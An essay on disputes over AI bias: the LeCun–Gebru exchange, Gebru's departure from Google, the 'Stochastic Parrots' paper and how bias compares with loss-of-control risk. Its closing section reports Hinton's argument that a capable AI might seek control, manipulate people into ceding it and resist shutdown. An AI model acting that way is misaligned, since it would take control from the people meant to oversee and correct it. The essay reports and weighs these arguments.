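The same data therefore produce different errors for the minority depending on which error measure is used, which is consistent with El Mhamdi's general point. But the effect here is the opposite of the one he predicted, because the minority has no influence on the result under absolute error and some influence under squared error. Real images have many pixels, and his prediction might hold for some system, but he gave no evidence for it in the tweet.

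Balancing the data would solve the problem under squared error, because when the groups are the same size the best guess is 0.5 and everyone's error is 0.3. But under absolute error, every guess from 0.2 to 0.8 would be equally good, so a program could still favour either group.

This example does not explain why PULSE turned Obama into a white man, because PULSE never compares its output with the true photo pixel by pixel. Menon and colleagues avoided that approach because minimizing squared error produces a blurred average of all the faces that fit the low-resolution image.

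### The same data in a smaller model

Sara Hooker argues in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* that design choices can change a model's accuracy for under-represented groups. Her examples are how long developers train the model and whether they use differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model reveals about any one person in its training data.

Engineers often compress a model after training it, which offers a direct test of whether bias comes from the training data alone. Pruning deletes the parts of the model that contribute least, and quantization stores its numbers less precisely. If either method changes a group's results, the training data alone can't be responsible. In 2020 Hooker and others showed that both methods can amplify bias in image models, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026).

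The results for language models are mixed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization increased stereotyping and unfairness but reduced toxic language, and mostly did not widen gaps between groups. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which used 13 bias benchmarks, reports that quantization can amplify or suppress bias. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) notes that average scores can hide such changes. If stereotyping gets 5 points worse for one group and 5 points better for another, the average stays the same.

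Compression can also help reduce bias. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) added a bias penalty to the formula that guides quantization, which significantly improved the balance between fairness and performance.

These results refute the claim that bias comes only from data, but LeCun denied making that claim. They don't support a general rule that algorithms make bias worse. LeCun did claim that data are the main source of bias in modern systems, because neural networks learn features from raw inputs instead of using ones that people design. Maxim Raginsky replied that this needed proof, since what a system learns depends on how its data, architecture, training algorithm and loss function interact.

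The hospital software is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim, since much of its bias came from the choice to predict cost instead of illness. But one counterexample can't show which cause of bias is most common, and neither LeCun nor his critics had counted how often each cause occurred.

### Bias and harm

LeCun and Gebru were also answering different questions, since he was explaining a bias and she was writing about harms. In her tutorial, which VentureBeat quotes, she had said, "Fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math." She wanted computer vision researchers to look at how people use their technology to marginalise others.

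In *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter about the dispute, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng imagines a company that builds a program to help payday lenders set their interest rates. Neither the data nor the program discriminates. But lenders in California can charge 459% on a 14-day loan of $100, and Black Americans use such loans disproportionately, so even a perfectly fair program would hurt them more than other people. Gebru's point therefore stands even if LeCun was completely right about PULSE, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. LeCun's fifth cause of bias, deployment, overlaps with her point.

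LeCun's remark about engineers is harder to defend. He was right that a biased product usually does more damage than a biased paper. Deborah Raji, who had co-written the repeat audit of face software, replied that research sets norms for the engineers who build products. LeCun told The Verge that he had never even hinted otherwise. PULSE illustrates her point. The Duke researchers built it on a generator that Nvidia researchers had trained, and the public was soon using it. David Ha, a Google researcher, objected that it does not help for researchers to measure progress on biased data and then ask engineers to retrain everything on unbiased data.

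The Duke researchers responded by publishing a model card, a short document that reports how a system performs for different groups. Gebru had helped invent the format in 2019.

### Lecturing or good faith

LeCun's critics said that he had lectured an expert and policed her tone, objecting to how she spoke instead of addressing what she argued. The philosopher Shannon Vallor observed that his 17 tweets had not asked Gebru any questions and had ended by telling a Black woman scholar to control her emotions. Guillory said that LeCun had neither refuted nor asked about any of her points. Khari Johnson of VentureBeat wrote that LeCun never appeared to engage with Gebru's research, even though CVPR's organisers had called her tutorial "required viewing for us all".

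Johnson overstates his case in places. He describes LeCun as suggesting that Gebru avoid getting emotional, but the tweet was about "people like us". He also writes that researchers shouldn't have to convince LeCun of "established facts". LeCun accepted the established fact that bias can come from more than data, and the cause of PULSE's bias had not yet been established.

LeCun's defenders thought he was patient and that people had misread him. He said the thread was also meant for readers who knew less than Gebru. *The Fight for Ethics in AI's Lossy Compression Problem* suggests that his opponents looked at his profile picture and imagined a stereotypical clueless white man. It also calls the choice between blaming data and blaming models "a rhetorical bid for power" by AI ethics researchers. The tweets support the complaint that critics attacked a view he didn't hold, since he never wrote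 "only" and he listed other causes within a day or so.

Some of the advice LeCun received would also have prevented him from correcting the misreading. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher who believed LeCun meant well, told him not to defend or explain himself even if the criticism was unfounded. That might help someone who has hurt a colleague's feelings, but a scientist has to be able to say when his claims have been misread.

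Each side is partly right. LeCun did answer the accusation that he had reduced everything to data, so he was not using Gebru's tone as an excuse to avoid it. But he explained basic points to someone who had published on them, ignored the tutorial she recommended, and then asked for calm. He may have done this in good faith and still been condescending. Kurenkov, who attributes no bad intent to him, suggests he could simply have thanked her and said he hadn't meant to imply that data were the only cause.

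### Criticism and dismissal in the exchange

Gebru's first objection was criticism, because she disputed a specific claim, that harm can be reduced to a problem with datasets, and pointed to a tutorial that gave her reasons. However, LeCun had not made the claim so strongly. Her demand that he listen to marginalised people gave him a reason to watch the tutorial, but it could not settle where PULSE's bias came from. She was entitled to end the conversation rather than argue, but this left his claim about PULSE unanswered.

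LeCun's list of causes was a substantive reply, but his request for an unemotional discussion addressed none of Gebru's claims. He came closest to dismissal when he said she was unwilling to discuss the substance, since she had already told him where to find it.

Many bystanders offered real criticism. Goldberg, who later criticised Gebru's paper on language models, agreed that biased data make biased systems but added that systems can amplify even a slight bias. El Mhamdi's tweet was also criticism, despite its doubtful example, because readers could work through it and find the problem.

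People on both sides were dismissive. One of LeCun's critics judged his motives, telling him that he clearly hadn't hoped to learn anything. One defender argued that if anyone was an expert on bias, it was a Turing Award winner, although the prize has no bearing on whether his claim was true. Another defender told LeCun that a "popular mob" had chosen him. The essay defending him is also dismissive when it suggests that AI ethics researchers mostly respond to the people who design models by telling them to be less white.

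Johnson treated the episode as a sign of a systemic problem at Facebook. He noted that one analysis had found no Black employees at the AI research lab LeCun founded. That figure is relevant evidence about the lab, but a quarrel between two famous people is weak evidence of how a whole field behaves. Twitter rewards anger, and researchers with mild opinions may not have posted. Several senior figures, including Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, took Gebru's side on the technical question, so the dispute doesn't show that the field's leaders as a group dismissed her work.

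The exchange shows that a leading scientist could answer an expert on bias without engaging with her research, and that he could be attacked for a view he had never stated. To find out how common either is, researchers would need a random sample of disputes, including ones that nobody famous joined. They could then compare how often replies to bias researchers and replies to other computer scientists address the claims made.

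## Gebru's departure from Google and the paper behind it

In December 2020, five months after her dispute with LeCun, Gebru lost her job at Google in an argument over a paper on the risks of large language models. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". Both the paper and Dean's reasons are public, so readers can check this charge of one-sidedness.

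### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier research in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and ran no experiments of their own. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. The published paper lists four authors, one under the name Shmargaret Shmitchell. In her slides for a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credits four Google researchers besides Gebru: Margaret Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

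In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," Bender and colleagues examine the burdens created by the growth of language models and who bears them. BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 340 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Switch-C, from 2021, has 1.57 trillion, about 4,600 times as many.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" starts with the energy use and financial cost of large language models. It cites a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and others that developing one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. In machine translation, a gain of 0.1 points on a standard quality score could cost $150,000 in computing. The paper argues that theLMs mostly benefit people other than those who suffer from climate change. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, but nobody was building comparable models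 for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

The second argument concerns training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can narrow the range of voices further. The makers of one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, and so also removed pages written by and for gay people. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for a dataset that is undocumented and has become too big to document afterwards. They recommend that teams collect only as much text as they have the budget to document.

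Third, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that models absorb the biases in their training text. BERT, for example, associates phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Testing can't find every bias, because testers have to decide in advance which groups to check. Their tools can also be biased, since some toxicity detectors rate a sentence as more toxic just because it names a marginalised group. A model trained on old text may also preserve views that people have since abandoned.

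The fourth argument is that language models do not understand language. Their training text contains only form (the words themselves), not what the words refer to or what the writer wanted to achieve. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the point in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. But when the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered sticks or bears.

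"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that good test scores do not settle whether a language model understands language, because models can exploit accidental clues in the tests. Suppose each question has two possible answers, exactly one of which contains the word "not", and that answer is right 70% of the time. A program that always picks the answer with "not" scores 70% without reading the questions. If the testers rewrite the questions so that this answer is right half the time, the program's score drops to 50%.

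Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. They call it a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by probability. Readers nevertheless tend to assume that fluent text comes from someone who means it. The researchers warn that such text could spread stereotypes, fill extremist message boards or hide translation errors. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

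### Two months at Google

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) is the most detailed account of her departure. In September 2020, 40 employees met to discuss the future of large language models, and nobody invited Gebru's team. Gebru wrote to Bender that month, and they decided to work together. When Gebru told Dean about the draft, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

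Vice reports that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and that Google approved it the next day. VentureBeat (2020) puts the approval in September, citing a letter by Gebru's supporters at Google, and adds that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed the paper. The conflict began about six weeks later:

- **19 November:** Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. She gave her until 27 November.
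- **26 November:** Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, read her a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send. It complained that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak. It also said that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.
- **27 November:** Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper.
- **30 November:** Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had carried out the order. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that Kacholia did not engage with the reply.
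- **1 December:** Gebru sent two emails, one to Kacholia and one to a staff mailing list.
- **2 December:** Kacholia ended Gebru's employment.

In the email to Kacholia, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and if it set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she'd had time to make sure her team was stable.

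The other email went to a list for women at Google Brain, the company's leading AI lab, and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference". She complained that she had been ordered to retract a paper without a proper discussion, accused Google of silencing marginalised voices, and suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on its leaders.

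Kacholia replied that Google could not agree to the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, she said this was because parts of the mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

### Resignation or dismissal

Dean told staff on 3 December, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Gebru says Google fired her, though the two sides largely agree on what happened. She had threatened to leave at a later date to be agreed with Google, but Google made her leave at once.

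Vice reports that California law treats a worker as fired if they give notice for a future date and the employer dismisses them immediately. Gebru had offered to negotiate a date rather than naming one, so the rule may not fit her case exactly. Still, "fired" is the better description of how her job ended, because Kacholia chose the timing and cited Gebru's conduct as the reason, and Bengio did not know of any resignation. Dean is right that Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her terms.

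In his email, Dean listed Gebru's demand to know who had reviewed the paper, but not her offer to remove her name in return. He also said she had told colleagues to stop work on diversity programmes, but she had more narrowly urged them to give up on documents and discussions and make leaders accountable instead. By the test for one-sidedness, these omissions count against Dean, because they make her look less willing to compromise than she was.

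### Protests and a second dismissal

By 4 December, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. By 15 December, more than 2,600 employees had signed, along with 4,300 others. The letter called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". The signatures show how many people were angry, but most signatories had no inside knowledge of the review.

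On 16 December, the remaining members of Gebru's team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Fortune (2020) reported that they asked for apologies from Dean and Kacholia, a public commitment to academic integrity, and an offer for Gebru to return "at a higher level". Nine Democrats in Congress also wrote to Pichai. FAccT, the conference that had accepted the paper, dropped Google as a sponsor.

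Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, believed racism and sexism had contributed to Gebru's exit. She wrote a program to search her work email for notes she had kept on alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules and taken confidential documents. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both statements could be true, since an employee can break a security rule while collecting evidence of discrimination. On the day Google fired Mitchell, it announced changes to its diversity policies following an investigation into Gebru's departure, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI.

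### Dean's objections

Dean gave staff three reasons for rejecting the paper. The authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks. It described the environmental cost of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies". It also raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it.

The complaint that the paper was late is accurate, but lateness does not explain the order to withdraw it. Gebru's supporters at Google published data showing that most internal approvals came just before the deadline and that 41% came after it. If Google seldom enforced the rule, breaking it can't have set this paper apart.

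Dean overstated his case on efficiency but had found a real weakness. The published paper mentions several ways to shrink models, a workshop on efficient computing, and tools for tracking energy use. MIT Technology Review found that the draft also covered such work among its 128 references. But the figure of 284 tonnes was a poor example because it included an automated search for the best model design, which few developers carry out. Strubell's estimate for training BERT once was about 0.65 tonnes (1,438 pounds), less than a four-hundredth as much.

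The figure also turned out to be wrong. In April 2021, David Patterson, Dean and others at Google and Berkeley published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, which found that it was 88 times too high. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient equipment than Google used, and that the search tried out full-sized models when it had used small ones. The true figure was about 3.2 tonnes. Bender and colleagues could not have cited this correction, because it appeared a month after their paper. If Google's reviewers already knew about the mistake, they could have told the authors, who could have fixed it in a sentence.

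Dean's objection about bias also has some basis. MIT Technology Review noted that the draft discussed research on measuring bias, but Dean was asking about research on reducing it. The published version discusses filters and suggests that further training on carefully chosen text might help, but says little about other methods. A fuller account would have helped readers judge how serious the problem was, but it would not have refuted the claim that the models were biased, since the existing methods had not removed the bias.

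FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper, and its authors presented it on 10 March 2021, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). The acceptance weakens Dean's claim that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", if he meant an ordinary academic bar. But it doesn't establish that every number is right, because the 284-tonne figure passed review. The published version includes links its authors checked in January 2021, which shows that they revised the text after Google saw it, so it is an imperfect guide to the draft.

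Withdrawal was an odd remedy for missing citations, even if all of Dean's criticisms had been correct, especially as Gebru had asked how to revise the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, the Google researcher who had advised LeCun not to defend himself, wrote that Google had checked his papers for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the literature review". Google later said that managers had given Gebru little written feedback partly because they feared she would circulate it inside the company.

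Dean did not withdraw his criticism, and he repeated the complaint about the energy section so often that some colleagues joked about putting it on his tombstone. In February 2021 he said he was sorry that Google had not handled the situation "with more sensitivity", and in May he admitted that its reputation had suffered. In April 2022 Bloomberg ran a story about a Google paper that cited the research. The paper introduced a new language model, PaLM, and Dean was one of its many authors. Google's researchers evidently considered the research part of the relevant literature, though citing a work doesn't mean agreeing with it.

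### What one case can establish

Gebru's exit followed several conflicts, so it is hard to identify a single cause. For two years she had criticised Google's treatment of women and Black employees. In 2020 she accused colleagues on a mailing list of ignoring her warning about a text generator, and one researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". Others at Google valued her frankness.

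Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw the paper before Gebru sent either email, so the emails can't explain that instruction. They can help explain why Google ended her employment the day after she sent them. Many companies would part with a manager who set conditions for staying and urged colleagues to seek outside pressure. But Gebru might not have done either if she had received written objections and a chance to answer them.

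The case establishes that Google could order its own ethics researchers to withdraw a critical paper about a technology it used in its search engine, after approving the paper and without letting the authors revise it. It does not show how often this happened. Dean pointed out that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her co-authors at the company. Gebru replied in her interview with MIT Technology Review that Google had "watered down" earlier results. Outsiders would need a list of submitted papers, the changes reviewers required and the reasons they gave to tell whether critical papers fared worse than others. (Google's wider rules on publication are a separate matter.)

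### Criticism from other scholars

Critics without a stake in Google's business also found fault with the paper. Besides charging that it took one-sided political views, Goldberg argued that it was wrong to focus on size, because small language models can be harmful too. He was right about stereotypes, which small models also learn, but some of the problems do grow with size. Larger models use more energy to train, and larger datasets are harder to document. Bender and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are more likely to reveal personal information from their training text.

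Michael Lissack attacked the paper more harshly in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). He complained that the authors had presented advocacy as research, had not stated their assumptions, and had listed harms as though benefits didn't matter. The last complaint goes too far. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that large models perform better on many tasks, and they discuss how better speech recognition could provide captions for deaf people. They then suggest ways to keep that benefit, such as improving speech recognition by other means or marking machine-written text so that software can detect it.

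Lissack does identify a gap, though. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends collecting only as much text as a team can document, but it never estimates how much worse the resulting models would be. A reader can't tell from the paper whether they would lose a little accuracy or most of their usefulness. Such an estimate could change the paper's conclusion, so its absence is better evidence of one-sidedness than the missing citations.

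"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also claims, without measuring it, that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the general population. It cites as evidence that young men are overrepresented on Reddit, that women write little of Wikipedia, that harassment drives people off social media, and that GPT-2's training data included 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums. This shows that the data contained such material and gives reasons to expect that these views were overrepresented. Showing that they were would require comparing the share of text expressing them with the share of people who hold them.

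The philosophical argument has critics too, including Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill. Their paper *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. A person who has never seen a postage stamp can know that people buy stamps, stick them on letters and can't use them twice. A model could learn such relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the training data alone can't show that a model lacks meaning, and that researchers have to examine how the model's internal states relate to one another.

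Bender and colleagues could reply that they connect meaning to what speakers intend to communicate as well as to concepts. A model might represent everything about stamps without intending to tell anyone about them. This reply supports a narrower claim than the word "parrot" suggests to most readers.

### The paper's claims in late 2026

The paper's warning about energy has held up better than the figure it used as an illustration. The study that corrected the 284-tonne figure also estimated that training GPT-3, the best-known large model of 2020, had emitted 552 tonnes, about what 110 people emit in a year at 5 tonnes each. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has since fallen steeply, but companies have also built bigger models and many more data centres. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, reports Gebru's view that the data centres aren't really necessary.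 Her paper does not make that claim, which would require evidence that smaller systems could do the same work.

**Training data.** In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and others examined the collection that its makers had filtered with the list of 400 words. They estimated that the filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and about 6% of those in white American English. This strongly supports the worry about filtering. The paper also shows that researchers can document a huge dataset after the fact, at least in part, which Bender and colleagues had doubted. Outsiders can't do this for the leading commercial models, because the companies don't publish their training data. Gebru told Scientific American in June 2026 that AI research was "corporate-driven and sloppy", and gave poor documentation as one reason.

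Models do learn biases from text, as the tests of ChatGPT's replies to different varieties of English suggest. Mitchell (2024) told a US Senate committee that, in her experience, collecting more data tended to reproduce the same biases, but she co-wrote the paper, so her testimony is not independent support. The paper gave little idea of how much developers could change a model's behaviour after its initial training. In the simulated hiring tests, chat models tended to favour Black candidates and women, the opposite of what a reader of the paper would have expected.

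Bender and colleagues thought that even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language. That prediction now looks wrong, because leading companies release new models several times a year, though they don't train each one from scratch, and many chatbots can look up recent web pages. A model can still favour older views if its developers choose poor sources, but the cost of retraining is no longer the only obstacle.

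The paper foresaw services that write students' essays, and such services are now common. It also correctly warned that people can mistake fluent text for reliable text. A confident false answer misleads readers whether or not the program understands anything, so this warning doesn't depend on the paper's argument that language models are parrots.

Of the paper's claims, recent results most challenge the one about understanding. AI systems built on language models have proved famous open problems in mathematics, in some cases with proofs that a computer program has checked line by line. They cannot have copied these proofs from their training data, because the proofs did not exist yet. Haphazard stitching is also a poor explanation. If a program had a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of getting a 1,000-step proof right would be 0.99^1000, or about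 1 in 23,000.

As a sceptic could point out, a program can produce thousands of attempts and let a proof checker throw out the bad ones, which makes the result more reliable. But a checker can only check proofs that something else has written. For a hard problem, there are so many possible proofs that blind search would practically never find a good one, so the system has to use the relations between mathematical ideas to decide what to try. In mathematics, that is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding.

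Agents add a different kind of evidence. An agent can take on a programming job that would occupy an experienced engineer for a full day, and it has to read unfamiliar code, change it, run tests and correct its own mistakes. A program that tracked only which words tend to follow one another would soon fail at this. Agents still make mistakes that a careful engineer would avoid, so competence on one job is weak evidence of competence on the next.

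Part of the explanation is that these systems no longer quite fit Bender and colleagues' definition of language models as systems trained to predict text. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for correct answers and working code, and many models learn from images too. Someone could therefore accept that text alone provides only form and still think the newer systems have learned more than form.

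Experiments on simpler models count against even this narrower position. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and others trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. A model trained only on sequences can therefore learn to represent what produced them. Othello is much simpler than the real world, so the experiment doesn't prove that a text model represents the real world equally well.

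None of this shows that AI systems are conscious or that they mean what they write in the way a person does. Better performance also doesn't affect the point Bender and colleagues made about accountability. A person who gives false advice can be held responsible for it, but when a chatbot does, someone has to decide whether the company that runs it is responsible.

In October 2026, Gebru was still calling AI products "faulty, unreliable systems", according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). This is a fair warning to people who rely on a chatbot's unchecked answers, but it is one-sided as a general description of what AI can do, because it leaves out the strongest evidence against it, AI's results in mathematics and programming.

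### Gebru since 2020

In December 2021 Gebru launched DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, with more than $3.7 million in funding; she did not return to the technology industry. A year earlier, she had told MIT Technology Review that researchers needed choices beyond corporate or military money. DAIR brings together academics, activists and engineers, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026).

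On 30 September 2026, Gebru was named one of four winners of the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize often called the "Alternative Nobel". ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reports that the foundation chose them from 200 nominations and honoured Gebru for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". Right Livelihood's *2026 Award Presentation* (2026) gave 1 December as the date of the Stockholm ceremony. The award shows that losing her job did not end her influence, but it is weak evidence of how a less famous researcher would have fared. The foundation was also honouring her aims and her work as a whole rather than checking the claims in one paper.

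Gebru's memoir is titled *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*. Verso, its British publisher, plans to release it on 2 March 2027.

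## Is bias a lesser problem than loss of control over AI?

Some scientists accept that AI bias is real but consider it minor compared with the danger of losing control of AI. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people cannot stop or correct it. At worst, it would be an existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) defines this mainly as a risk of human extinction. The paper notes that people on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably, so it is often unclear which risks they are comparing.

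### Hinton's remark and Mitchell's reply

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, left Google in spring 2023 and began warning publicly about AI. In a CNN interview that May, he said the concerns of Gebru and other earlier critics "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people "and taking over".

Three days later he gave PBS a fuller account, which Bennett and Cuevas published. He listed fake news, polarisation and unemployment as risks, and said that many other people were already talking about "bias and discrimination". Asked whether his warnings distracted from such harms, he replied that they were "very important concerns, and we should be working on those too". One reason he concentrated on an AI takeover was that it would threaten every country, so he thought governments might cooperate to prevent it, as they had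 done to prevent nuclear war.

Hinton argues that an AI could seek control without hating people. Someone gives a capable system a reasonable goal and lets it choose subgoals, as a person who wants to catch a flight first gets a taxi. More control helps with almost any goal, so the system may seek it. If it is much better than people at manipulation, it may talk them into handing control over. Swoboda and colleagues add that a system has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer reach its goal.

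O'Brien (2023) reports in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after Gebru, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power there, especially about Gebru's exit. She called it "a privilege" that he could skip over discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography to worry about "something farther off".

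Her complaint about his silence is a fair criticism of his conduct. He partly answered it on PBS by saying that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves. But whether he defended a colleague in 2020 doesn't affect whether AI could take over. Her complaint that he was passing over present harms applies more to his CNN remark than to the PBS interview, which took place two days after her comments appeared.

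### When a ranking is a dismissal

Anyone with limited time has to rank problems, so ranking bias second does not in itself dismiss it. Hinton ranked the problems by the risk of extinction and described how AI could cause it, in terms that others can dispute. But that measure makes the comparison too easy, because nobody had argued that biased face software would cause human extinction. To decide what to work on, people also need to know how likely each harm is and how far extra effort would reduce it.

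People who compare the two problems by expected deaths can still rank them differently if they disagree about how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose a takeover would kill all 8 billion people. If the chance is 1%, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, which is worse than almost any harm from bias. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, and a single biased hospital program could matter more.

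Whether each problem can be solved also matters. The maker of the hospital software removed most of the bias by changing what the software predicted. Hinton told a conference at MIT that he was "not sure there is a solution" to losing control of AI. His doubt is a reason to put more scientists on the problem, but it also means money spent on reducing bias may bring more certain results.

### Experts' estimates of the danger

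*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or human rights.

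The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Neither discrimination nor AI pursuing its own goals was in the top five, although "dangerous capabilities" overlaps with loss of control because it includes deception and self-copying. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as before, and 9% if they took practical precautions. Even with precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, including the three on discrimination and toxicity, so they did not regard those harms as minor.

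Saeri and colleagues warn that these numbers are beliefs, not measured frequencies. People who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study can't test Hinton's comparison directly, because its top level covers both a $100 billion loss and the end of humanity. The researchers also didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk.

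Another survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), did ask about extinction. A majority of the researchers who responded gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded. There are no past AI takeovers to check these guesses against, but the survey shows that researchers worry about this risk too, not only company executives.

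Some researchers object to how people divide AI harms into bias and catastrophe. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that none named Black communities. It argues that researchers classify documented harms to Black people in health care and hiring as bias, and that the line between bias and catastrophe "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe the harm is.

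Small errors in software that scores millions of patients a year could do more total damage than one dramatic accident. But the counts do not show why researchers classify harms as they do. Safety papers mostly describe what a model does, and 37% of them mention no harm. Only 28 of the papers, or 1.3%, addressed catastrophic risk. To show that the classification depends on who is harmed, researchers would have to compare equally severe harms to different groups.

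### The distraction argument

Many critics reply that talk of extinction is itself harmful because it distracts people from present problems. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature made this case, and the technology journalist Paris Marx made it again in October 2026, according to Goodman (2026), in *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*. The argument has three premises:

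1. People have limited attention for the dangers of AI.
2. Talk of extinction draws that attention away from present harms.
3. AI companies benefit from the shift.

This claim is about the effects of talking about extinction risk, so it could be right even if the risk is real. Some versions of it also dismiss the risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, quotes critics in The Washington Post who said that claims of existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". That remark describes the people who make the claims but doesn't address whether the claims are true.

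Attention is limited at any given moment, but the total can grow. Suppose a parliament spends 10 hours a year on AI, all of it on bias. If warnings of extinction lead it to spend 30 hours on AI, 12 of them on bias, then bias gets two more hours than before, even though its share has fallen from 100% to 40%. If the parliament still has only 10 hours for AI and gives four of them to extinction, the time spent on bias falls to six hours.

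### Experiments with news headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings change people's opinions. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

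The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
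| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, with a usual cutoff of 0.05) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 27 hypotheses in that experiment. Without the correction, a 5% error rate would produce one or two false positives on average, even if the headlines had no effect on anything. The negative effect disappeared in the repeat test, with 4,800 people. Only the first result in the table, +0.18, stayed significant, and it goes against the idea of distraction.

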